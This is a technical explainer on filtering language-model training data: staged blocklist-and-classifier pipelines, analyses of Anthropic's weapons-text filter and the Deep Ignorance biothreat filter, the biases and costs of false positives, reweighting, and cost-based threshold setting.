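Another way to combine two filters is to run both on every item and flag any item that either one flags. This can raise recall and cannot lower it, but it keeps the false positives of both filters and saves no computation.

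Filtering by keyword first and then by classifier suits subjects with a technical vocabulary, because it is hard to describe, say, how a virus replicates without using some of the terms in a good blocklist. Needless reassurances can be phrased in almost any words, so a keyword stage might miss many of them. For a habit like that, the developer may do better to run the judge on all the fine-tuning data.

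*Alignment Pretraining* used a blocklist with no second stage and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents. It describes such a filter as probably unsuitable for production and suggests staged filters or fine-tuned classifiers instead.

### Anthropic's search for weapons-related text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

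| Method | What it does | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named-entity matching | Measures the density of listed names in a document | Lowest |
| FastText | Weighs single words and pairs of words | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Scores the document with a small model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted judge | Asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet to apply a written definition | High |
| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how predictable the text is to an ordinary model and to one trained on harmful documents | High |
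| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but with a model that has harmful examples in its prompt | High |

A model trained on harmful documents should predict other harmful documents well. A holdout-loss filter therefore flags any document that such a model predicts much better than an ordinary model does.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods by $F_1$, except for named-entity matching, which covers only some kinds of harm. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

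$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The $F_1$ score is low if either precision or recall is low. A filter with 100% precision and 10% recall has an $F_1$ of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average of the two is 0.55.

The two highest $F_1$ scores, 0.96 for the prompted judge and 0.94 for the small fine-tuned classifier, measure how well each distinguished harmful from harmless synthetic answers to test questions. For the harmless set, Claude answered ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions. For the harmful set, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful answered questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

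Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the full pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small classifier instead. They tried it alone and in two combinations, then trained models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on the same number of unfiltered examples.

Only the combination in which the prompted judge checked the classifier's flags failed. The resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Presumably the judge released many of the documents that teach the answers, though some of the difference could be chance. Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that the definition of harm may be too subtle to put in a simple prompt, but that a classifier can learn it from examples.

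The other combination also flagged documents with a high density of listed names, but this did not consistently improve results. The classifier may already have caught most of those documents.

They therefore chose the small classifier alone. Filtering with it at a threshold of 0.939 reduced accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so accuracy above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. No other test showed a significant loss at that threshold, including tests of general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose and code. Results for mathematics were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

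This is good evidence that a small classifier can remove some dangerous knowledge, but the size of the effect is less certain, since Chen and colleagues appear to have picked the filter and the threshold after seeing results like these. They also don't report how much text the classifier removed, so readers can't calculate its precision.

### The *Deep Ignorance* pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues give much more detail and directly compare a blocklist with a staged filter. Their target was "biothreat proxy knowledge", biology that isn't dangerous in itself but is related to knowledge that is. To define it, they relied on WMDP's collection of research papers, which had 24,453 on such subjects and 66,360 on general biology.

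The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers on the target subjects and then checked that each was relevant. A term went on the blocklist only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of them.

The second stage is a fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large. Since nearly all the labelled cases were scientific papers, a classifier trained only on them might have failed to recognise the same knowledge in a news article. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also had Llama 3.3 70B judge about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged. The final training set had 198,184 documents, of which about a third were cases.

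The whole staged filter added 0.83% to the arithmetic operations needed to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model. More than two thirds of the added operations went on writing and labelling examples for the classifier. After that, the main filtering run needed no large language model.

The filter probably took more GPU time than its operation count suggests. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. If it used all of them throughout, that is about 2,900 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,600 needed to train one model. But a developer can use the same filtered corpus to train many models.

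The blocklist may not have been worth having as a first stage. Running the classifier on the flagged pretraining documents took 0.22% of the training operations. If those documents were of average length, running it on every pretraining document would have taken about 2.6%, so the blocklist saved less than 3% of the training operations. It also left in the corpus any unwanted document with fewer than two listed terms.

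### What the 98% recall covers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of documents. On the first, which was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, precision was 58% and recall was 98%. The second set added 7,664 web pages, and precision dropped to 44% while recall stayed at 98%.

The added pages came from the 75,000 that Llama had judged, all of which the blocklist had already flagged. The test therefore counted every case among them as caught and every acceptable page as a wrong flag. The published figures support this, since they imply about 6,600 more wrong flags on the second set than on the first, and the added pages included 6,637 acceptable ones.

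The test could not include a web page that the blocklist had missed. The 98% recall applies to papers like those the terms came from, and to rewritten versions of them. A forum post describing the same procedure in everyday language might contain none of the terms, and nobody has measured how many such pages there are.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that recall must have been high enough, because the filtered models did so badly on WMDP's questions about the target subjects. Their poor results are reasonable evidence that few useful documents got through, but the questions are technical too, and may use the same vocabulary as the blocklist.

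### How many flags were right

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the training data itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. One can roughly estimate it by treating the classifier's decisions as correct.

The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, 0.94% remained flagged after the second stage. The blocklist's precision was then

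$$\frac{0.94}{8.42} \approx 11\%$$

By this measure, using the blocklist alone removed about 31 million documents needlessly.

Llama labelled 8,538 of the roughly 75,000 flagged web pages it processed as cases, which is also about 11%. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

The estimated precision on the pretraining data is far below the 44% and 58% on the test sets because cases are much rarer there. They made up about 1% of the pretraining data, compared with 43% of the first test set. Precision was lower even though the blocklist wrongly flagged only about 7.6% of the acceptable documents in the pretraining data, compared with about 53% of those in the first test set.

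The estimate also depends on the classifier's threshold. For most of their experiments, O'Brien and colleagues used a much lower one, 0.0105, which they chose so that the filter would remove about 5% of the midtraining data. They report how much midtraining data remained flagged at both thresholds:

| Data | Flagged by blocklist | Classifier threshold | Still flagged | Implied precision of blocklist |
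|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 8.42% | 0.5 | 0.94% | 11% |
| Midtraining | 9.36% | 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% |
| Midtraining | 9.36% | 0.0105 | 4.96% | 53% |

At a threshold of 0.5, precision is twice as high in midtraining as in pretraining. This makes sense because nearly a quarter of the midtraining text came from academic papers, where the target subjects are more common. Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 raises the estimated precision in midtraining from 22% to 53% without changing the blocklist or the documents. The estimated number of midtraining documents removed needlessly falls from about 6.5 million to 3.9 million, only because the classifier now classifies more of the removed documents as cases.

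The 53% is probably too high. O'Brien and colleagues print 12 randomly chosen documents that the staged filter removed from the midtraining data at the lower threshold, two from each of six sources. At least four are plainly false positives: a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises. Twelve documents are too few for a new estimate, especially because some sources supplied far more of the removed text than others. But O'Brien and colleagues also say their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

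The estimates of 11% and 22% could be too low, because a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 will miss some true cases. Labelling 400 randomly chosen flagged documents would give an estimate accurate to within about 5 percentage points, if experts could agree on the labels.

### What each combination did to the model

O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and four on filtered data. For each phase of training, they filtered the data for those four with either the blocklist alone or the staged filter (at a threshold of 0.0105). The "unfiltered" data had not been filtered for biology, but its source corpus, DCLM, had already been heavily filtered for quality, partly with fastText. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) calculates that DCLM's standard filters leave only 2.1% of the original web text.

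They measured biology knowledge in two ways, both using WMDP questions with four options, so chance is 25%. For the multiple-choice test, they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The cloze test presents each option separately and checks which one the model gives the highest probability after the question.

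The general tests were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). All the results are percentages:

| Pretraining filter | Midtraining filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
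| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Staged | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Staged | Staged | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| Staged | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

All four filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on tests of the target biology. Their cloze scores were within two points of chance. On the multiple-choice test, they lost only between a third and a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because some answers can be inferred from the options.

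The differences between the filters are much smaller. The four filtered models' averages over the two biology tests are within about one point of each other, which could easily be chance, since there is only one model per combination. Using the blocklist in both phases gives the lowest average, as we would expect because it removes the most data, but the staged filter's average is only slightly higher.

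Nearly all of the staged filter's apparent advantage on the general average comes from LAMBADA. Without LAMBADA, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the filtered ones range from 58.3% to 59.2%. LAMBADA scores also look erratic. In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained two models further on multiple-choice exam questions, and the models' LAMBADA scores rose by 8 and 10 points.

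The MMLU results are more informative. Both models whose midtraining data was filtered with the blocklist alone scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model, while the two with staged filtering in midtraining scored 0.1 and 1.0 points below it. This fits the idea that the classifier keeps useful science that the blocklist alone would remove, and MMLU includes some biology, but the differences are small.

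O'Brien and colleagues trained another model with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 in both phases, but the results table unfortunately omits it. That filter removed only about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the blocklist, so if it suppressed the target knowledge just as well, most of the blocklist's flags were unnecessary.

O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly a tenth of their corpus with little effect on general tests, so they came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This may be even more so for larger models, which can learn from fewer examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether such models need increasingly extensive filtering as an open question. If they do, the documents a filter misses could be too few to teach a model with 6.9 billion parameters but enough to teach a much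 larger one.

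## What wrongly removed text costs

O'Brien and colleagues judged the harm from their filters mainly by general tests, which average over many subjects and can hide a serious loss in one of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 fine-tuning responses, the filter deleted 196 of the 9,800 acceptable ones, or 2%. If those 196 were chosen at random, the trained model would probably be no worse. But a filter's mistakes are seldom random. If all 196 came from 300 good answers about animals and fantasy games, the model would lose about two thirds of its examples on those subjects, and the false-positive rate would still be 2%.

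Wrongly removing text causes four kinds of harm, and each needs its own test. Several of these tests use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each token of a text.

| Cost | What would reveal it | Would ordinary benchmarks detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer training tokens | Higher loss on every kind of text | Yes, if the filter removes a lot |
| Lost knowledge close to the target | Questions on neighbouring subjects, scored separately | Only if they cover those subjects, and the average dilutes the effect |
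| A skewed picture of people and dialects | Loss and output quality compared group by group | Hardly ever |
| A weaker ability to recognise the unwanted thing | A test of detecting it | No |

Correct removals add to the fourth cost and sometimes to the third, so even a perfect filter would not avoid them entirely.

### Fewer training tokens

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what filtering does to a model's general ability. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on many versions of C4, this time without its word list, and of the Pile, a mixture of web pages, books, research papers and code. For some versions they removed documents that scored high on Perspective, a toxicity classifier built for online comments. For others they removed the documents that a quality classifier rated least like Wikipedia and books. They then fine-tuned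 each model to answer questions and compared its scores with those of a model trained on all the data:

| Removed from C4 | Share of data left | Change in average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most toxic (threshold 0.7) | 86% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic (threshold 0.5) | 76% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic (threshold 0.3) | 61% | −2.7% |
| Lowest quality (threshold 0.975) | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality (threshold 0.9) | 73% | +1.2% |
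| Lowest quality (threshold 0.7) | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Three of these models were trained on about three quarters of the data, and their scores ranged from 3.1% below the unfiltered model's to 1.2% above. Which documents a filter removed seems to have mattered more than how many, since one model did slightly better with less than half the corpus.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss from toxicity filtering may still come from having less text. Training a comparison model after deleting the same number of documents at random would have settled this, but they didn't do so. They also trained only one model per setting, so changes of about 1% could be due to chance.

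All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with much less data probably trained on some of it more than once. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that the best share of a corpus to keep depends on the amount of training compute. A longer run presumably has to repeat a small corpus more often. If so, a small experiment could underestimate how much losing the removed tokens would harm a large model.

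A more precise filter can get a similar benefit while removing less. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the C4 word list removed 21% of the data and reduced toxic output by 26%. Perspective at a threshold of 0.7 removed 14% of the data and reduced toxic output by 24%.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues filtered much more harshly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 that excluded documents scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter removed about 25 times as many documents as a cutoff of 0.5 would have.

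The model trained on the smallest version had about the same loss on C4 as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. Measuring loss made this large drop in performance easy to detect, but reading the model's output would not have revealed it. Human raters found its writing about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent as the unfiltered model's, with differences of at most two percentage points.

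Welbl and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting, which occurs when a model learns its training text too closely and gets worse on new text. This suggests that the model trained on harshly filtered text did worse mainly because of which documents were missing. This is an inference, because they didn't train a comparison model on data with the same amount of text removed at random.

### Lost knowledge close to the target

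Filters tend to wrongly flag acceptable text that resembles their target. A pornography filter, for example, may flag text about anatomy. In a 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues report that the Dolma toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about how to examine a wart. Their two annotators cited practical information as a reason to keep 76 of the 500 sentences in the sample, and a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54.

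Longpre and colleagues show that an average score can hide this kind of loss. They removed whole sources from the Pile, one kind at a time. Without PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers and abstracts, scores on biomedical questions fell by 5.8%, but the average over all questions fell by only 1.2%.

Other sources can sometimes make up for removed text. Removing the collection of academic papers did not lower scores on academic questions, most of which were at school level, but removing the Common Crawl web pages lowered them by 5.9%. The web pages evidently covered much of the material in those questions. They might do the same for a subject that a filter had partly removed, unless the filter had also removed it from the web pages.

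Quality filters also risk removing specialised writing. The classifier that Longpre and colleagues used gave low scores to biomedical papers, academic papers and code, so a strict threshold could remove much of this text. On C4, though, the mildest quality filter improved model performance in biomedical and academic subjects by about 6%, more than in any other subject area. C4 consists of web pages, so the filter probably removed mostly junk.

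Filtering can also weaken abilities other than factual knowledge. Under the harshest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried, accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of last-word prediction, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model with 417 million parameters had about the same overall loss as the filtered model but scored 41.9%. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and books scored as the most toxic source in the Pile, so the filter may have removed a lot of text that resembles fiction. However, the milder toxicity filters that Longpre and colleagues tried lowered scores on questions about books by at most 1.4%, which is evidence against this explanation.

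Before training a model, a developer filtering out a verbal habit can look for this harm by comparing how much text the filter removes from each subject. The developer should test a filter for creature metaphors on questions about pigeons and requests for fairy tales, and a filter for emotional validation on conversations about grief.

### A skewed picture of people and dialects

A filter can pick up bias against a dialect from the labels people give its training examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely crowdworkers were to have labelled it offensive in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the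 other (0.35).

Classifiers trained on these labels learned the same association. One flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, but only 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was still higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, presumably because the labellers had called most tweets in that dialect offensive and the classifier labelled them the same way. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

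Sap and colleagues then had new workers judge 1,351 tweets to test whether knowing about the dialect would change the labels. Workers who saw only the text judged that tweets in African American English could offend somebody 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The lower figures aren't necessarily right, since about three quarters of the workers were white and some may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. But workers labelled the same tweets differently depending on what they had been told, and a filter would learn whichever labels the developer used.

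Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied how four methods of making a language model less toxic affected GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. None of the methods filtered pretraining data, but one came close by fine-tuning the model on comments labelled non-toxic. The others steered the model's output or chose among several outputs. All four relied on labelled online comments.

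They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared dialects, using pairs of tweets with the same meaning. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on their counterparts. With another steering method at its strongest setting, the ratio was almost 400.

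Crowdworkers also compared the models' continuations of both kinds of tweet with GPT-2's. Quality fell further when the prompt was in African American English, and the detoxified models' continuations often went off topic. Training on comments and testing on tweets caused some of the general decline, but this doesn't explain why quality fell further for one dialect.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern with actual training filters. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering created a gap by raising the loss more for sentences about the women, and it widened an existing gap between African American English and white-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, the loss increased most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than those about European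 Americans.

Even a group-by-group comparison of loss can miss a severe skew. Suppose a filter removes a random 99% of the documents about female actors, and a model learns the remaining corpus perfectly. Each document about a female actor becomes at most 100 times less probable, so its total loss rises by at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6. Over a document of 100 tokens, that is only 0.046 per token. Nearly all of the increase comes where the text first makes clear that the actor is female, and the words after that are as predictable as before. But if the original corpus had equal numbers of documents about male and female actors, the model would now write about roughly 100 male actors for every female one.

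Welbl and colleagues prove the general result for filters on a model's output. If every text of $n$ tokens passes the filter with probability at least $\epsilon$, the loss per token rises by at most $-\ln(\epsilon)/n$. A small gap in loss is therefore poor evidence of fairness, although a large one is good evidence of bias. A developer should also count how often each group appears in the model's output, and in what roles.

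More recent audits suggest that the direction of the skew depends on the type of filter. The word lists and toxicity classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested generally removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, but quality filters removed mentions of men more often. One quality filter, trained to prefer text like Wikipedia, removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women. Another, trained to prefer web pages that Reddit users had upvoted, removed 44.6% and 33.1% respectively.

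The quality filters weren't much use against harmful text either. The Wikipedia-based filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the sentences the other filters had flagged as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to keep filters from making vulnerable groups rarer in the data.

Some of the skew may come from correct removals. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered data. A developer may well want to remove such text, but the remaining text will still mention fewer women. (The study covers only named people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, so it says little about how filters treat everyone else.)

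Text about the same groups can be filtered again once the model is in use. Stranisci and colleagues also tested guardrails, which are models that screen a finished system's inputs or outputs. Among the sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. A model trained on less text about a group may therefore also have more of its answers about that group blocked.

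*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested whether any unusual spelling or grammar causes errors in filters that screen prompts for image generators. It compared the effect of rewriting a prompt in a dialect with the effect of adding a similar amount of random typos. For one filter, LatentGuard, rewriting prompts in African American English raised the share flagged by 18.75 percentage points more than typos did. Rewriting them in Indian English had almost no extra effect, so unfamiliar grammar alone doesn't explain the result. Another filter flagged slightly too few prompts in African American English. A developer could run the same comparison on a training-data filter without training a model.

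Developers can also easily blame the wrong filter. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined queer slang in the Dolma pipeline, which filters for both toxicity and quality. A trained model's accuracy in predicting the slang was related to the quality scores but not significantly to the toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that replacing only the toxicity classifier might not help much.

### A weaker ability to recognise the unwanted thing

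A model trained on few insults may be less likely to produce them, but it may also be worse at recognising them. This matters if the developer wants to use the model for moderation or to filter the next corpus.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples of toxic text and then tested how well they could detect it. The score they used is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect detection. When they filtered the pretraining data, C4, at a threshold of 0.3, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the test where the unfiltered model had done worst, and from 91.1 to 90.2 on an easier test. Fine-tuning on labelled examples evidently did not make up for what the model missed in pretraining.

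A shortage of text is an unlikely explanation for the drop. The quality filter that left only 46% of C4 improved detection by 1.8% on average, while this toxicity filter left 61% and reduced it by 5.2%. (The best detection scores came from a model whose training data had lost its least toxic documents instead.)

Welbl and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different test. They trained a toxicity classifier on the internal activations of their language models. Its $F_1$ was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the most heavily filtered one. The heaviest filtering also raised the model's loss by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic and by 7% on those least likely to be.

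Question-answering tests and overall loss would not have revealed this weakness. Filtering out habits could have a similar effect. For example, a model trained on data without flattery might be worse at pointing out flattery in somebody's draft. However, these experiments tested only toxicity, and a model would probably still recognise a habit that is easy to describe, such as mentioning goblins.

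### Reweighting in DALL·E 2

Developers can correct some of the skew without changing the filter. OpenAI did so in 2022 for the image generator DALL·E 2, after its filters had caused a model to generate almost exclusively images of men for the prompt "a ceo".

The filters were classifiers for violent and sexual images. OpenAI began with a few hundred labelled examples of each category and a few hundred acceptable images, then used two methods to choose more images for people to label. To reduce false positives, it set the classifier's threshold low enough for nearly 100% recall, and people labelled the flagged images, most of which were harmless. This method could not find images the classifier missed, so OpenAI also took known violent or sexual images that versions of the classifier had got wrong and searched the unlabelled data for similar ones.

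For the final filter, OpenAI favoured recall over precision, reasoning that a developer can always teach a model more later, but making it forget something is much harder. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's policy, so precision was below 50%.

To measure the side effects, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering, which took only a few minutes even with hundreds of millions of images. Captions containing "woman" became 14% rarer and captions containing "man" 6% rarer. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by only about 8.5%, which seems too small to explain the results for "a ceo". The filter may have removed more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model may have exaggerated the difference.

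OpenAI suspected both an excess of sexualised images of women in the original data and bias in the classifiers themselves. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* mentioned both again.

The correction gives more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter removed most often. The same arithmetic works for text. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents in a dialect and 9,000 others, and a filter removes 40% of the first group and 10% of the second:

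| | Before filtering | After filtering | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dialect | 1,000 | 600 | 1.45 | 870 |
| Other | 9,000 | 8,100 | 0.967 | 7,830 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,700 | | 8,700 |
| Dialect's share | 10% | 6.9% | | 10% |

Each group's weight is its share of the data before filtering divided by its share afterwards. During training, the developer multiplies the loss on each document by its group's weight, which has much the same effect as showing the model some documents more often than others.

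Real data rarely comes sorted into groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Given equal samples from both, the weight for an image $x$ is

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

In the example, a dialect document has a 59% chance of coming from the unfiltered sample and a 41% chance of coming from the filtered one, so its weight is again 1.45.

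This second classifier must not be too accurate. If it could identify exactly which documents the filter would remove, it would give every remaining document the same weight, 0.87 in the example, so the weights would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but not reproduce the filter's decisions.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and the model then behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had seen bias. As OpenAI says, the word counts are only a rough measure, but they are encouraging because the filter and the weights used only the images, not the captions.

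Reweighting can only use the documents that the filter kept. If the 600 surviving dialect documents are mostly song lyrics, the model will be trained on more lyrics but still on little ordinary conversation. And if some of them contain examples of the unwanted behaviour that the filter missed, those examples will get extra weight too.

### Can other text replace it?

A developer can also replace removed text from a larger pool. Web text is plentiful, and standard quality filters already discard most of it. This addresses the first problem well if the replacements are of similar quality.

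Replacing removed text doesn't correct a skew if the new text goes through the same filter. To get back to 10,000 documents in the example above, the developer would have to screen about 1,494 more. The filter would keep about 90 in the dialect and 1,210 others, so the dialect's share would still be 6.9%.

Targeted replacement works better. A developer who has lost useful virology text can add selected textbooks, and one who has lost text in a dialect can look for more and have speakers of the dialect check it. But replacement text may be scarce. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.07% of C4's documents are in African American English. Automatic selection can also bring in the wrong text. In C4, a dialect model misclassified lists of search terms as African American English.

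Replacing the removed text can't make up for a model's weaker ability to recognise insults, because the filter is meant to remove the text that would best teach that ability. If the filter works, the replacement text will contain few insults.

In fine-tuning, removed text is easier to replace because a teacher model can write more. If a creature filter has deleted most of the good answers about pigeons, the developer can have the teacher write a few hundred new ones. The new answers need an exemption from the filter, or it will delete most of them too. Somebody also has to read them, since the teacher may still show the unwanted behaviour.

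## Setting the threshold

Removing good text and missing an example of the unwanted behaviour are both harmful mistakes. A developer who can say roughly how much worse one is than the other can calculate where to set the threshold.

### The decision rule

Suppose an item has probability $p$ of being a case. Let $W$ be the cost of wrongly removing an acceptable item and $M$ the cost of missing a case. Removing the item has an expected cost of $(1-p)W$, and keeping it has an expected cost of $pM$. Removal is the cheaper choice when $pM > (1-p)W$, which rearranges to

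$$p > \frac{W}{W + M}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any choice between two actions. The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong removal. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the developer should delete even items that are 95% likely to be fine. Banks do something similar when they refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

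Low precision can therefore be rational. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 flagged another 30 cases and 588 good responses, and precision dropped to about 20%. That looks like a bad trade. But if a miss costs 20 times as much, missing those 30 cases is as bad as losing 600 good responses, so the lower threshold is just worth it. The relevant figure is the share of cases among the newly flagged items, here 4.9%, and not the precision of the whole filter. (The items scoring just above 0.4 probably include even fewer cases, so the best threshold may be a little higher.)

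The costs can also differ from item to item. With Elkan's illustrative costs for card fraud, a bank should refuse a \$50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a \$1,000 payment if it is above 4%. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes the general solution of setting a separate threshold for each record. A developer could use a higher threshold for removing text that is hard to replace, such as writing in a rare dialect.

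Elkan also warns against measuring the costs from different baselines, an easy mistake with filters. An answer about tax that contains a trolling remark still teaches something about tax, and deleting the answer loses that information along with the remark. $M$ should therefore be the harm done by the remark minus the value of the rest of the answer.

### When a score is a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the items scoring 0.1 are cases. A classifier can rank items very well without being calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million UK patients. The models were almost equally good at ranking patients, but at a risk threshold of 20%, one selected 110 of every 1,000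 men for treatment, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated their risk.

Classifiers for harmful text have the same problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. On prompts written to get around safeguards, the classifier WildGuard had an $F_1$ of 92.8%, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points.

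A common cause of miscalibration is a training set with too many cases. If cases and acceptable items each look the same in the corpus as in the training set, and only the base rate differs, Elkan's correction is simple in odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ is the score, $\pi$ is the share of cases in the training set, $\pi'$ is the base rate in the corpus, and $p'$ is the corrected probability. If cases make up half the training set but 0.2% of the corpus, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.2%.

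*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a version that works without knowing the training mixture. The developer labels a pilot sample and shifts every score's log-odds by the same amount, until the average score equals the share of cases in the sample. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) starts from a similar idea, matching the average score to an estimate of the base rate.

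A uniform shift can't fix overconfidence, which makes high scores too high and low scores too low. Liu and colleagues had some success with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant and so pulls extreme scores towards the middle.

For a single threshold, though, the developer can skip all this and label a few hundred items that score close to it. If 4.8% of 400 such items contain the unwanted behaviour, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. That is usually precise enough, since the developer is only guessing how much harm each kind of error does.

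### What 0.0105 and 0.939 imply

The rule can also be applied in reverse, since a threshold $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a wrong removal. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

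Applying this to the two published filters gives strange results. The threshold of 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance* implies that missing a document is 94 times as bad as wrongly removing one. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 implies that wrongly removing a document is 15 times as bad as missing one about weapons of mass destruction. Two teams with such similar aims are unlikely to have disagreed about this ratio by a factor of more than 1,000.

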